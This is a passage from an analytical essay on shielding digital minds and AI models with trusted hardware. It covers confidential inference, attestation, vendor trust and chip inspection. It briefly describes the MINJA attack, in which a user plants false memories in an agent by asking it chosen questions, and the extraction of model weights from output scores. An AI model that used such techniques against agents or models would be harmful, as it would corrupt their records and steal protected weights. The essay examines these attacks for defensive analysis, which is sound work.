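Proving "does not harm this mind" is much more difficult. It would require a function H that takes a mind's state and returns the amount of harm, and a proof that H stays below some limit for all inputs. Nobody knows how to write H. Measuring pain instead would not be adequate, because people choose painful things such as hard exercise or hearing the truth about a dying friend.

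Even if someone wrote H, the theorem would be false for a faithful emulation of a human being, because some inputs would distress anyone. No proof could exist, so the processor would never run the mind. A program could satisfy the theorem by changing the mind so that nothing distressed it, but that would break the rule against editing. The program only partly determines how a mind fares, since the host supplies most of the mind's experience.

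Yang proposed replacing vague requirements, such as that a car's steering "works properly", with narrower ones that can be proved, such as that the wheels respond within a fixed number of milliseconds. Comparable rules for an emulation might say that signals in its simulated pain nerves never exceed a certain level, or that the program always pauses when the mind asks it to. These rules would prevent some of the crudest torture, but a host could still tell a mind, in a calm voice and at a normal volume, that its children were dead. Yang recognised that a formal rule may have loopholes, and that in a computer "there is no judge which can make this assessment".

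Even the narrow rules are hard to write for an AI system, because it has no known reference for pain. The privacy and editing theorems would still apply to it unchanged.

The proposal also depends on who writes the theorems. Yang worried that companies might make them so specific that only the companies' own programs could pass, though he was optimistic that simpler rules would prevail. If the theorems were fixed in the chip, nobody could correct a badly worded one. If they could be changed, someone would need the authority to do so, and the machine would probably check that authority with a signature.

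He explicitly set aside the question of trust in the hardware. A proof about a program depends on the processor carrying out every instruction, and Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One made the processor skip some. A proof can also rest on a false assumption about cryptography. For example, someone could have proved AMD's signature check correct by assuming that nobody could find two files with the same CMAC value.

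One of Yang's readers, Andrew Martin, saw proof-carrying code as an extension of security chips such as the TPM, not a rival. That seems the right way to use it for a digital mind. Proofs could cover privacy and freedom from editing, where the requirements are precise, and would remove many of the flaws that made approved programs dangerous. Human reviewers would still have to approve the rules for what reaches the mind. They would also have to approve F itself, because whether a set of update rules reproduces a particular person depends on that person's brain.

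## What present systems for shielding AI models achieve

Some companies already run AI models on hardware that shields them from the host, a practice engineers call confidential inference ("inference" means using a trained model to produce an answer). This is the nearest existing case to a digital mind behind tamper-resistant hardware. The companies built these systems to keep users' data from the people who run the servers, and sometimes to keep a developer's weights from thieves, not for the model's own sake.

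Apple has published the most complete design, Private Cloud Compute. Introduced in 2024, it handles requests too demanding for the user's own iPhone, iPad or Mac. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security firm Pattern Labs published a study of confidential inference that considered how to protect both customers' data and Anthropic's model weights.

### One request, from the phone to the server and back

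Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens when a phone needs a larger model for a task, such as summarising a letter from the user's doctor. The phone first receives a short list of available servers, each with a certificate showing that Apple checked its hardware and an attestation of the software it is running. The phone checks both, then encrypts the letter so that those servers can decrypt it but the machines that relay it cannot.

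One of the servers decrypts the request using a secret key that stays in a separate security processor. The model works on the plain text, and the server returns the answer. The server then deletes the request, and it periodically discards the areas of memory that handle requests in case anything remains there. It also encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so nobody can later read data that a program wrote there by mistake.

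The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise to keep no user data can hold only if the servers just answer requests. If Apple also used them to train models on users' data, the data would leave traces in the weights.

Most large models run on graphics processors, so a request that arrives in a protected virtual machine on the main processor must then cross to the graphics processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode protects this transfer. The graphics processor starts in a protected state and supplies its own attestation report. It releases the session keys only after the checks succeed, and data then travel encrypted between the two chips. The mode also disables the tools programmers normally use to trace what the chip is doing, because these tools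 could reveal protected data.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100, the first widely used NVIDIA chip with a confidential-computing mode, keeps other programs out of a protected region of memory but does not encrypt its own memory or protect its direct links to other H100s. The paper states that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid also describe Blackwell this way, but they assumed the protection works and measured only its performance overhead.

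The parts of an AI model's internal state are therefore exposed in different places. One part is the cached context, the intermediate results for the conversation so far, which the system saves so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word.

| Part of the internal state | Where it lies on an NVIDIA system | Where it is in plain form | What happens to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
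| Weights | The graphics processor's memory | Inside the chip, and in the H100's memory | They stay loaded for the next request |
| Activations | The graphics processor and its memory | The same places | New values soon overwrite them |
| Cached context | The graphics processor's memory | The same places | The service deletes it or keeps it for the next message |
| Stored agent memory | Usually a database outside the protected machine | In the database, unless somebody encrypts it separately | It may stay for years |

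### What Apple's servers will not run

Apple's servers run only programs that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can approve more programs while the server is running. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a distant computer and type commands. Apple also left out general-purpose logging, and staff receive only measurements and records whose format Apple fixed and reviewed in advance.

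These omissions remove several ways approved programs have done harm on other devices. A technician cannot switch on a service mode, as hackers did on the PlayStation 3, if the server has none. But an approved program could still have a flaw, and the ban on new code would not by itself stop a program that reads instructions from a text file, like the signed developer tool on the Xbox One.

### What a public log adds

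If the signer alone decides which attested hashes are acceptable, it can approve a special version of the software for one victim without anyone else finding out. Apple limits this power with a transparency log, a public list of the hashes of all the code its servers run. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is not on the list. Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without detection.

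Such logs usually keep a summary hash that depends on every entry so far, much as a TPM register depends on everything a machine has loaded. If Apple deleted an entry, the hash would no longer match the one outsiders had saved. Apple might still try to show one person a different list from everyone else's, so outsiders have to compare what they see. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac.

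Suppose a government orders Apple to sign a version of its server software that secretly copies users' requests. Without the log, Apple could install it on ten servers and nobody outside the company would know. But phones won't send requests to servers running the software until Apple lists its hash in the log, and Apple has promised to publish the program itself within 90 days. Researchers could then look for the copying code, though the program would be running in the meantime and the search would be harder because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

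A log would improve on simply sealing an emulation's data key to a signer, because the signer could still repair the emulator or approve a memory reader, but not in secret. The 90 days are a more serious weakness for a mind than for a phone user, because an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through about 246 years in that time. It would be safer to make the signer publish each new version and wait for reviewers to examine it before the hardware gave that version the key.

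### Hiding whose data a server holds

The makers of server chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into some of its servers, and tries to prevent the attacker from choosing whose data those servers receive.

An outside company relays each request and hides the phone's network address. A single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. As a hypothetical example, if there were 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 50 of them, an attacker who had broken into one server could decrypt at most about 0.5% of requests. The attacker also couldn't steer a particular person's requests to that server.

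This works because requests are short and the servers are interchangeable. An emulation would occupy the same machines for a long time, and anyone who decrypted it could probably tell whose mind it was. Moving it at random between hosts would increase the risk, because a single stop at a compromised host would expose the whole mind.

Apple's manufacturing precautions would be easier to copy. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer present. In a report published by Apple (2026), the auditors Ernst & Young examined management's claims about its controls over preparing these servers from May 2025 to April 2026.

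### Apple's software on Google's machines

In the original service, Apple itself designed the chips, ran the servers and signed the software. In June 2026 it announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The machines there combine Intel processors running TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA graphics processors, which NVIDIA says are Blackwell chips.

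Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections added for the Google machines in the service. Apple records each machine in an append-only ledger. Attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A separate protected virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the attested keys.

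These additions seem to be a direct response to the forged reports in the laboratory attacks. A stolen Intel key would not be enough if a second vendor's chip also had to attest to the machine, and a report from a machine missing from the ledger should fail verification. But neither measure would stop someone with physical access to a listed machine from reading its memory with an interposer.

Apple also decided not to rely on confidential computing alone. The usual design treats the host's software as hostile and ignores it. Apple includes that software in the trusted computing base, so it has to be open to inspection, and Google Cloud reports that the companies built an open-source version for this purpose. Apple announced the service before it was complete, and planned to add the remaining protections over the summer and publish a fuller security guide later in the year.

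### What the protection costs

Published figures for how much confidential inference slows a model vary widely, and some have been repeated without the conditions under which they were measured. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) reports that throughput, the amount of text produced per second, falls by about 2% for models such as Llama-3.1-70B on the H100. It also reports that latency, or waiting time, rises by 20 to 100% when memory placement and encrypted transfers are poorly configured. It attributes both figures to Chrapek and colleagues, but neither appears in the text of their study.

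Chrapek and colleagues report H100 results only for Llama2 7B, a much smaller model, which lost 4.4% to 7.5% of its throughput. The large penalties they report for memory placement came from ordinary processors. Spreading a model over two of them added 12% to 24% overhead under Intel's TDX and up to 230% in Intel's older enclaves. The range of 20% to 100% may be a loose summary of those results, in which case it does not describe the H100.

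The 2% figure probably comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B handling one request at a time. The model lost 2.29% of its performance on the H200, a later chip than the H100, and had no measurable loss on the H100.

That run was also unusually slow. The H100 produced about 2.5 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 132 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model had about nine times as many parameters but ran 53 times slower, so its software was probably inefficient. Encryption adds a fixed amount of time, which is a smaller share of the total when calculation is slow. The smaller model lost 6.85% of its speed on the same chip.

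Other measurements on the H100 are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. *EnclaveX* (2026) confirmed on the H200 that the loss shrinks when requests are longer and more of them run at once.

Asad and Grunseid give the clearest account of why protection slows processing. They ran the same work with protection on and off, on one server with eight Blackwell chips. Calculation inside the chips took almost no extra time with protection on. The delay came mainly from communication, including the commands that the main processor sends to the graphics processor. Sending one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without.

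The researchers then wrote a test program that sent about 181 commands for every step of text generation. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single unit, each step took only 1.04 times as long. This explains how well-tuned systems can lose 1% to 3% of their speed while unmodified software on the same hardware loses 30% to 40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably sells such systems, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

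| Measured by | Chip and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 6.85% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, compressed Llama-3.1-70B, one request at a time | 2.29% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
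| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200, well-tuned inference | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200, unmodified software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

A human-scale emulation would probably resemble the last row most, because its chips would have to exchange data at every step. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the overhead of protected training to encrypted traffic between chips. They did not measure traffic between separate servers, which an emulation would also need. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 for unprotected ones. An emulation whose speed was limited only by that traffic would run about 13 times slower. That is still far less than the roughly 100,000-fold slowdown when Moon and colleagues ran a small language model on encrypted text.

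### Agents that use tools and keep notes

Private Cloud Compute was designed to protect one question and its answer, but an AI agent works through many steps, calls other programs (its tools) and keeps notes for later. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for such agents, found that the evidence is strongest for inference and much weaker for everything else an agent does.

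An agent that manages a patient's medical appointments may run its model on protected hardware, but it usually keeps its notes about the patient in a vector store, a database that finds passages by their meaning. Forough and colleagues state that no deployed system of this kind protects long-term vector stores. If the notes are in an ordinary database, the host could read or change them. Researchers have already built protected databases for other uses, so the gap looks like unfinished engineering rather than a fundamental limit.

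Unless the designers added a counter or something similar, the host can also rewind the agent by restoring an old snapshot of the protected virtual machine. The agent might then book the same operation twice, or forget that the patient had withdrawn consent. The host can do this to existing agents without breaking any hardware.

When an AI agent contacts a clinic's booking service, the data it sends leave the protected machine, and the hardware can no longer control them. Even if the message is encrypted, the host can see which service the agent called and how often, and repeated calls to a cancer clinic could suggest that the person it is booking for has cancer.

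The agent may also pass part of the job to a second agent on another machine, which passes some of it to a third. Attestation can show which program ran on each machine, but not whether the third agent did what the patient originally asked. Forough and colleagues report that nobody has proposed a complete method for combining the evidence along such a chain. Omega, one of the fuller systems they describe, runs agents on AMD's protected virtual machines together with an H100 and checks a written policy before each tool call, but it does not fully solve freshness either.

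Some attackers can alter an agent's internal state without access to the machine it runs on. Narayan and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records in an agent's memory by asking it carefully chosen questions. The agent later retrieves those records and treats them as its own history. Signed code cannot prevent this because the approved program itself stores the false records.

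Shielding only part of a model to save time creates a further risk. One such scheme reused secret values, and Forough and colleagues cite an attack on it that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even a perfectly shielded model has to release its answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the answers can reveal some of the weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token it might produce next:

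z = W × h

The model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens, but h is much shorter. In the two small OpenAI models attacked, h contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, so the scores could vary in only that many independent ways. Someone who collects a few thousand sets of scores can work out the length of h and then recover W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. The attack cost less than $20 and used only the public interface. It did not reach the earlier layers, which hold most of a model's weights.

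An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, by training a second model on its answers. One of Christiano's readers raised this risk for digital minds. Chrapek and colleagues note that defences such as watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output or weights) mostly help an owner recognise a theft afterwards.

Confidential inference might even make this kind of copying harder to notice, because the operator can't read the requests to see whether they are designed to copy a model's abilities. The operator can still limit how many requests each customer makes, and credentials like Apple's might allow this without revealing who the customer is.

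### Protection for the model's own sake

None of Apple's five requirements for Private Cloud Compute concerns the model's interests. Forough and colleagues list nine security goals for agents. The one closest to protecting the model's interests is "model confidentiality", which treats the weights and the developer's instructions as proprietary material. The proposals that start from the mind's interests, such as Christiano's secure homes, concern minds that do not exist yet.

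In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and gave the models' possible welfare as one of its reasons. The promise covers only deletion, not reading, editing, copying or rewinding, and it depends on the company keeping its word.

If a present model did have interests, its developer would have the most power over it, and confidential inference barely limits that power. The developer can change the weights, start as many copies as it likes and rerun a conversation with different inputs. The rules that protect users might also harm such a model. Private Cloud Compute, for example, is meant to erase everything about a conversation once it has sent the answer, so a mind that valued its own continuity would lose its memory after every request.

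A system built for the model's benefit would have to let someone other than the developer block a change to the weights or a new program that could read them. Apple's design does the opposite, since its devices trust only software Apple has approved, even when that software runs on Google's machines.

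## Whether the vendor can be trusted with the keys

Apple decides which programs its shielded servers may run, and the chip makers vouch for the machines. A digital mind on similar hardware would be vulnerable to whoever held those two powers. Critics of trusted computing raised this problem more than twenty years ago on behalf of personal computer owners. Much of their argument also applies to a digital mind, but their preferred remedy could leave the mind defenceless, depending on who counts as the owner.

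### The 2003 critique

Seth Schoen, the EFF staff technologist who wrote the 2003 report, thought that memory isolation and sealed storage would help computer owners. He objected mainly to remote attestation. A changed hash may mean that a virus altered a program or that the owner altered it on purpose, and a distant party who demands attestation can refuse to deal with the computer in either case. Attestation therefore helps owners only if the distant party wants what the owners want.

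In 2003 some online banks accepted only Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank couldn't tell the difference. Attestation would defeat this trick, because the hardware would sign the browser's true identity. EFF also worried about Samba, a free file server whose developers had worked out how Microsoft's servers communicate. If Windows machines required attestation before exchanging files, Microsoft could shut Samba out permanently, and customers with years of data in Microsoft's system would find it very expensive to leave, a problem economists call lock-in.

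An emulation could be locked in to a vendor much more tightly than an ordinary customer. If only one company's emulator can open its data, the emulation can't move to a rival without that company's help, and it can't stop being a customer without ceasing to run. The company could charge the emulation nearly everything it earned.

Developers of trusted computing replied that owners could always decline attestation. EFF answered that people who declined would lose access to services they needed. Later that year Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, told Intel that the technology could reduce owners' control even if it was opt-in. Events have supported him, at least for phones. In a 2022 postscript to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the free-software campaigner Stallman reports that Google's attestation service prevents some banking apps from running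 on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

EFF's other concern was that a manufacturer might secretly build the hardware differently from its published design. Cryptographic chips hold secrets and can leak them in messages that look normal, including attestation certificates. The signature method that exposed Sony's key would allow this, because anyone who learns the random number k used in a single signature can calculate the secret key.

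A dishonest manufacturer could make a chip that chooses k, the secret number used in each signature, by a formula only the manufacturer can reproduce. The signatures would look random to everyone else and pass every check, but the manufacturer could calculate the chip's attestation key from the first signature it saw and then sign false reports in that chip's name.

### Owner override

EFF proposed a change called Owner Override. An owner who was physically present could make the machine sign an attestation describing any software the owner chose, whether or not the machine was running it. A virus couldn't do this, so remote parties could still detect changes the owner didn't know about, but they could no longer detect changes the owner had made deliberately. Employers would keep control of office computers because they own them.

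Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* supported an owner override, judging that it would remove most of the harm while preserving most of the security benefits. A Freedom to Tinker blog post discussed a stronger version that gives the owner all the data on the machine, and questioned the requirement of physical presence. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that companies in the industry had so far resisted the override.

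EFF admitted that the override would rule out "some interesting new applications", because nobody could send data to an adversary's computer and control what the adversary did with them. It was thinking of applications such as preventing cheating in online games and volunteer computing projects, and it thought the override was worth losing them. That is a reasonable judgement about games, but for an emulation on a stranger's computer, the whole purpose of the hardware is to control what an adversary can do with the data.

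### Who owns a machine with a mind on it

Under Owner Override, if the host counts as the owner, it could run a memory reader while signing a report that it is running emulator version 1. A friend who held the data key would find nothing wrong with the report and would send the key. Chuang and colleagues had to extract a key from a processor to forge such reports, but Owner Override would let every host forge them by design. A mind already sealed on the machine would keep some protection, because the processor would still derive seal keys from the true hash of the running code. The stronger version of the override would remove that protection too.

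The override looks very different if the mind holds it. Suppose employers hire only emulations that run an approved emulator, which suppresses boredom. A mind that had removed the suppression could use the override to conceal the change, much as a worker can keep quiet about taking a medicine. This resembles control over one's own body, and it is close to what EFF wanted for the bank's customers.

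But physical presence is the wrong test for an emulated mind, because the host can press a button on the outside of the computer and the mind can't. A button inside the virtual world would be little better, because the host could threaten the mind, or keep rewinding it, until it pressed the button.

One mind's override could also endanger other minds. A sadist could install an emulation of himself, have it sign a false report that the machine was safe, and receive someone else's data key. To prevent this, designers could let a mind refuse to give an attestation but not falsify one. EFF's reply about voluntary attestation would then apply to the mind, because a mind that refused might find no work and no host. A law against demanding certain attestations might protect the mind better than any feature of the chip.

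Another question is whether a mind should be able to bind its later self. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song, and Eve (2014), in *Tied to the mast?*, asked whether an ordinary computer is disloyal if it keeps to the user's earlier instruction after the user has changed their mind. Someone preparing for uploading might order the hardware never to release their data, even at their own later request, because the request might come from a tortured copy. But it might also come from a free person who needed to leave a failing machine. A waiting period would guard against a passing mood but not against a captor who can wait.

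### Free software beneath the mind

One participant in an online discussion thought uploaded people would want all the technology beneath them to be free software, which users may run, study, change and share. In this participant's view, uploaded people should be able to change it to suit themselves, and nobody should be able to use it to coerce them. Another participant distinguished brain data, which they considered personal and private, from the code that runs it. In the update equation, s and p would be private and F would be public.

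This division is attractive because outsiders could inspect F for hidden ways of reading the mind, but it does not by itself let the mind change F. TiVo sold video recorders that ran free software. Owners could read and edit the source code, but the recorders would not run an edited version because it lacked TiVo's signature. An emulation on signature-checked hardware could likewise find the line of code that was hurting it and write a correction, but it would still need the signer's permission to run the corrected code.

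Stallman objects to trusted computing more broadly, calling it "treacherous computing" because it lets someone else control a machine by keeping its secret keys from the owner. He warned that programs would keep downloading new rules, so a company or government that disliked a document could stop every computer from opening it. Applied to a digital mind, the same kind of rule could suspend or kill every copy of a person at once.

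Stallman contrasts this with an encryption program he would accept, GNU Privacy Guard, which gives the recipient an ordinary document to read, copy and forward. That suits a letter, but a host that received a mind this way could do everything the protection is supposed to prevent. When one person owns the machine and another is running on it, either is a plausible answer to his question about whom a computer should obey.

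Stallman reports that the developers of Microsoft's Palladium said whoever developed or collected information should have total control over its use. He thought this would overturn past ideas of ethics and law. An emulation might welcome the principle if it counted as the developer of its own memories. But a company that scanned the brain could claim total control on the grounds that it had collected the information.

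Defenders of the hardware can point out that EFF's own table of advantages includes running programs on "computers owned by untrustworthy parties" without exposing the data. Stallman concedes that the beneficial uses supporters describe are often real, but considers them unimportant compared with the loss of control. He may be right about people who own their computers. The defenders' case is much stronger for an emulation that can't own a computer, because it has little control to lose and much privacy to gain, but they still have to explain who chooses the approved programs.

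In *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012), Cory Doctorow described two ways to build a TPM. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted signing keys, and the owner can run only software signed with them. In "certainty", the owner chooses which signers the chip trusts, and the chip reports whether they have signed the software. A protected emulation would need a mixture of the two, in which the mind, or someone acting for it, chooses the signers and the host can't change the list.

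### When a court orders a signature

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone limited guesses at its passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI wanted software without those limits, but the phone would run only software that Apple had signed.

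The order required Apple to supply such software and suggested making it work only on that one phone. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write it. The company refused, arguing that the same demand would follow for other phones. In March the FBI dropped the request because an outside party had found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

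San Bernardino County, the attacker's employer, legally owned the phone and had consented to the search, so an owner override would have helped the FBI. The phone held the private data of someone who did not own it, just as rented hardware would hold the private data of an emulation running on it.

A similar order could force the vendor to sign a program that reads a mind's memory, if the memory is sealed to the vendor's signature. This wouldn't work if the memory is sealed to an exact program, but the government might then ask the vendor to sign a false attestation or hand over any chip secrets it had kept. A vendor that has destroyed a secret, or never knew it, can resist such a demand much better than one that has only promised not to reveal it.

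Disk encryption in Windows is an example of the worse arrangement, in which the vendor holds the keys. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity*, an advocacy page hostile to Microsoft, complains in a January 2026 entry that Windows sends the encryption keys to the company, which then can't refuse to give them to the FBI. In 2016 Apple would have had to write new software to comply, which gave it something to contest, but a vendor with a copy of a mind's data key would only have to hand it over.

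Governments may also act in secret. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new users in Britain, after newspapers reported a secret British order to provide access. An emulation that relied on such a feature might not learn why its vendor had withdrawn it.

### A vendor secretly owned by intelligence services

A vendor can at least object to a court order, but Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, had no reason to object to spying because intelligence agencies owned it. In 1970 the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. It sold machines to more than 120 countries over the years, and the agencies had many of the designs weakened so that they could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until the company was broken up in 2018.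 Journalists at the *Washington Post* and at German and Swiss broadcasters published the full story in 2020.

The customers were governments, and many had their own cryptographers. Swiss neutrality reassured buyers, but some had been suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he apparently knew nothing of the arrangement. Even so, the whole operation was not exposed for nearly half a century, several times as long as the Xbox One resisted hackers.

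The case shows that a vendor can betray expert customers for decades, so the lack of known cases today is weak evidence that vendors are honest. It doesn't show that any current chip maker is betraying its customers. A vendor for digital minds would also attract more interest than a maker of cipher machines, because its keys would open people's whole memories and not just their messages.

### German doubts about sovereignty

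Germany's federal and state data protection authorities have examined a related promise, that confidential computing lets Europeans use foreign clouds without trusting them. DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution by these authorities, points out that the technology grew out of the need to separate customers who share a machine. Keeping data from the cloud operator means defending against a completely different and much stronger attacker, since the operator has physical access to the hardware.

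According to the DSK, the protection doesn't have the promised effect if the operator has to give a third party physical access, or hand over or exchange keys or certificates. It also fails for anyone who doesn't trust the makers' and operators' assurances. Customers often can't check that the protection is switched on, because an application usually has to be specially written to pass the attestation on to them. The operator also still controls whether the data are available and can delete them unlawfully.

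Even so, the authorities recommend confidential computing as an additional layer, because it typically guards well against other customers and individual dishonest employees. This combination of advice seems right for a digital mind too. The resolution treats compelled access and a dishonest manufacturer, two of the main threats to such a mind, as outside what the hardware can guarantee, though it contains no new attack.

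In July 2026, SC Media reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and researchers were questioning whether confidential computing can deliver true digital sovereignty. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and few manufacturers are European. In a statement to the German parliament, BSI listed processors among the many strategic components for which Europe depends on suppliers outside the EU. In November 2025, BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, warned that relying on non-European technology brings "significant liabilities" (ANSSI, 2025).

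Moving the data centre to Europe may not put it beyond the reach of US law. In November 2026 Germany's digital minister defended American companies' "sovereign" clouds, which German subsidiaries run in Germany. In a critical commentary, *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, Beckedahl (2026) replied that the US Cloud Act also covers subsidiaries, and that a Microsoft France representative could not guarantee under oath that no data would go to American authorities. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, has published criteria for independent cloud use. Heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports an objection from a European cloud association, whose members compete with the large American companies. The association says that the criteria don't protect against US law and entrench dependence on those companies.

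Industry groups are more confident. In *Trust is Good*, a white paper announcement by the German internet association eco, Norbert Pohlmann says organisations can process data securely "without losing control over it". That is true against some attackers, but the DSK explicitly rejects the claim that control passes entirely to the user.

### A vendor that fails, is sold or loses interest

An honest vendor can still stop maintaining its product. In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), the BSI's vice president, Thomas Caspers, asked whether services could continue "even if the underlying conditions change suddenly". SAP sells cloud services to customers who worry about this, but the question also matters for an emulation that expects to outlive most companies.

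Intel has already withdrawn parts of its enclave system. It left enclaves out of newer desktop processors, so computers with those processors couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray films, because the playback software needed an enclave. In April 2025 it closed an online service that remote parties had used to check older processors' attestations. A program in an enclave on one of those older processors could keep running, but it lost its usual way of proving what it was. A digital mind running there would have found it harder to persuade a friend to send it anything secret.

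The sale of a vendor is more dangerous if it includes the signing key. When the genetic-testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' genetic data became part of what bidders competed for. An organisation led by the firm's co-founder won with a bid of $305 million, but a bankrupt vendor's signing key could go to any highest bidder, which might be a company that wanted the minds' labour.

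The vendor could instead leave a copy of the key with a trustee, though this gives a thief another copy to steal. Designers might write a rule into the hardware that gives control to a group of guardians if no update arrives for five years. But the host controls the network and can block updates, making it look as if a working vendor has shut down. The chip would need signed evidence from several outside parties that the vendor had shut down, and a reliable way to measure elapsed time.

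### Rebuilding the program from its source

Several remedies are meant to reduce how much anyone has to trust the vendor. One is reproducible builds, which let people check that a program was compiled, or translated, from the source code they can read. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the time and the folder's name. If the developers remove these differences, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and instructions gets an identical file.

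Five reviewers could then compile emulator version 2 on their own computers and compare their hashes with the vendor's. If all five matched, the friend with the data key would know that version 2 came from the published source. The comparison would expose a back door added during the vendor's build, as in the SolarWinds attack, because the reviewers' copies wouldn't contain it. It would miss a back door in the published source, since every copy would include it.

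Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could contain a backdoor that doesn't appear in its source code. He first altered a compiler to add a secret password of his whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both changes from the source, and each new compiler built from that clean source by the old one would still contain them.

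Five reviewers who used the same infected compiler would all get the same infected emulator, and their hashes would match. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source, and T an unrelated compiler. Write X(S) for the file that compiler X produces from S, and compare A₁ with B₁:

A₁ = A(S)
B = T(S)
B₁ = B(S)

A and B are different files because different compilers made them. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same source and behave identically, so A₁ and B₁ must match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, A₁ will contain it too, but B₁ will not unless T has the same trick. The test also requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.

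Thompson warned that someone could hide the same kind of trick at any lower level, including the processor's microcode. Even if a reviewer tests the compiler and rebuilds the emulator perfectly, the host's chip may still not run the program as written.

### Open and inspectable chips

The vendor could publish the chip's design too. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second, "guarantee" processor to each AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, encrypt data leaving the chip, and check or enforce rules about what the chip does. Both processors and all their memory would be inside an enclosure that erased the secrets inside if anyone tampered with it. The design would be open source, and rival states would monitor the supply chain until they were satisfied.

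The proposal is about agreements between countries on AI, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model, but several parts would also suit protecting a digital mind's privacy. Putting the memory inside the enclosure would prevent attacks that use the cheap boards researchers have placed between server processors and their memory. One suggested use is to encrypt a model so that only specified other devices can decrypt it, and an emulation could move between machines in the same way.

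Other parts of the proposal would put a mind at risk. To keep the devices up to date, the guarantee processor could block its chip unless it received new firmware regularly, for example every three months. If the signers then went bankrupt or quarrelled, every mind on these chips would stop within three months. The proposal's possible basic rules include "irrevocably allowed workloads", and running an existing mind would be an obvious candidate. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules, so the hardware doesn't settle who has authority.

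Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also want the enclosure to resist attacks by governments, which no commercial server hardware currently does.

Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random-number generator by changing only the chemical doping of some transistors, which leaves their visible layout unchanged. Other researchers later found such changes with an electron microscope, but this kind of inspection generally destroys the chip. Inspectors therefore have to rely on samples. If a fraction f of the chips is bad and they examine m of them at random, then

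Pr(at least one bad chip found) = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If one chip in a thousand is bad, examining 100 chips finds a bad one only about 9.5% of the time. A human-scale emulation might need thousands of chips, and one bad chip that leaked the shared data key would be enough to expose the mind's data. A vendor with a particular victim in mind could evade inspection by altering a single chip after the inspectors had chosen their sample. This would be harder if someone acting for the mind selected chips at random at the moment of delivery.

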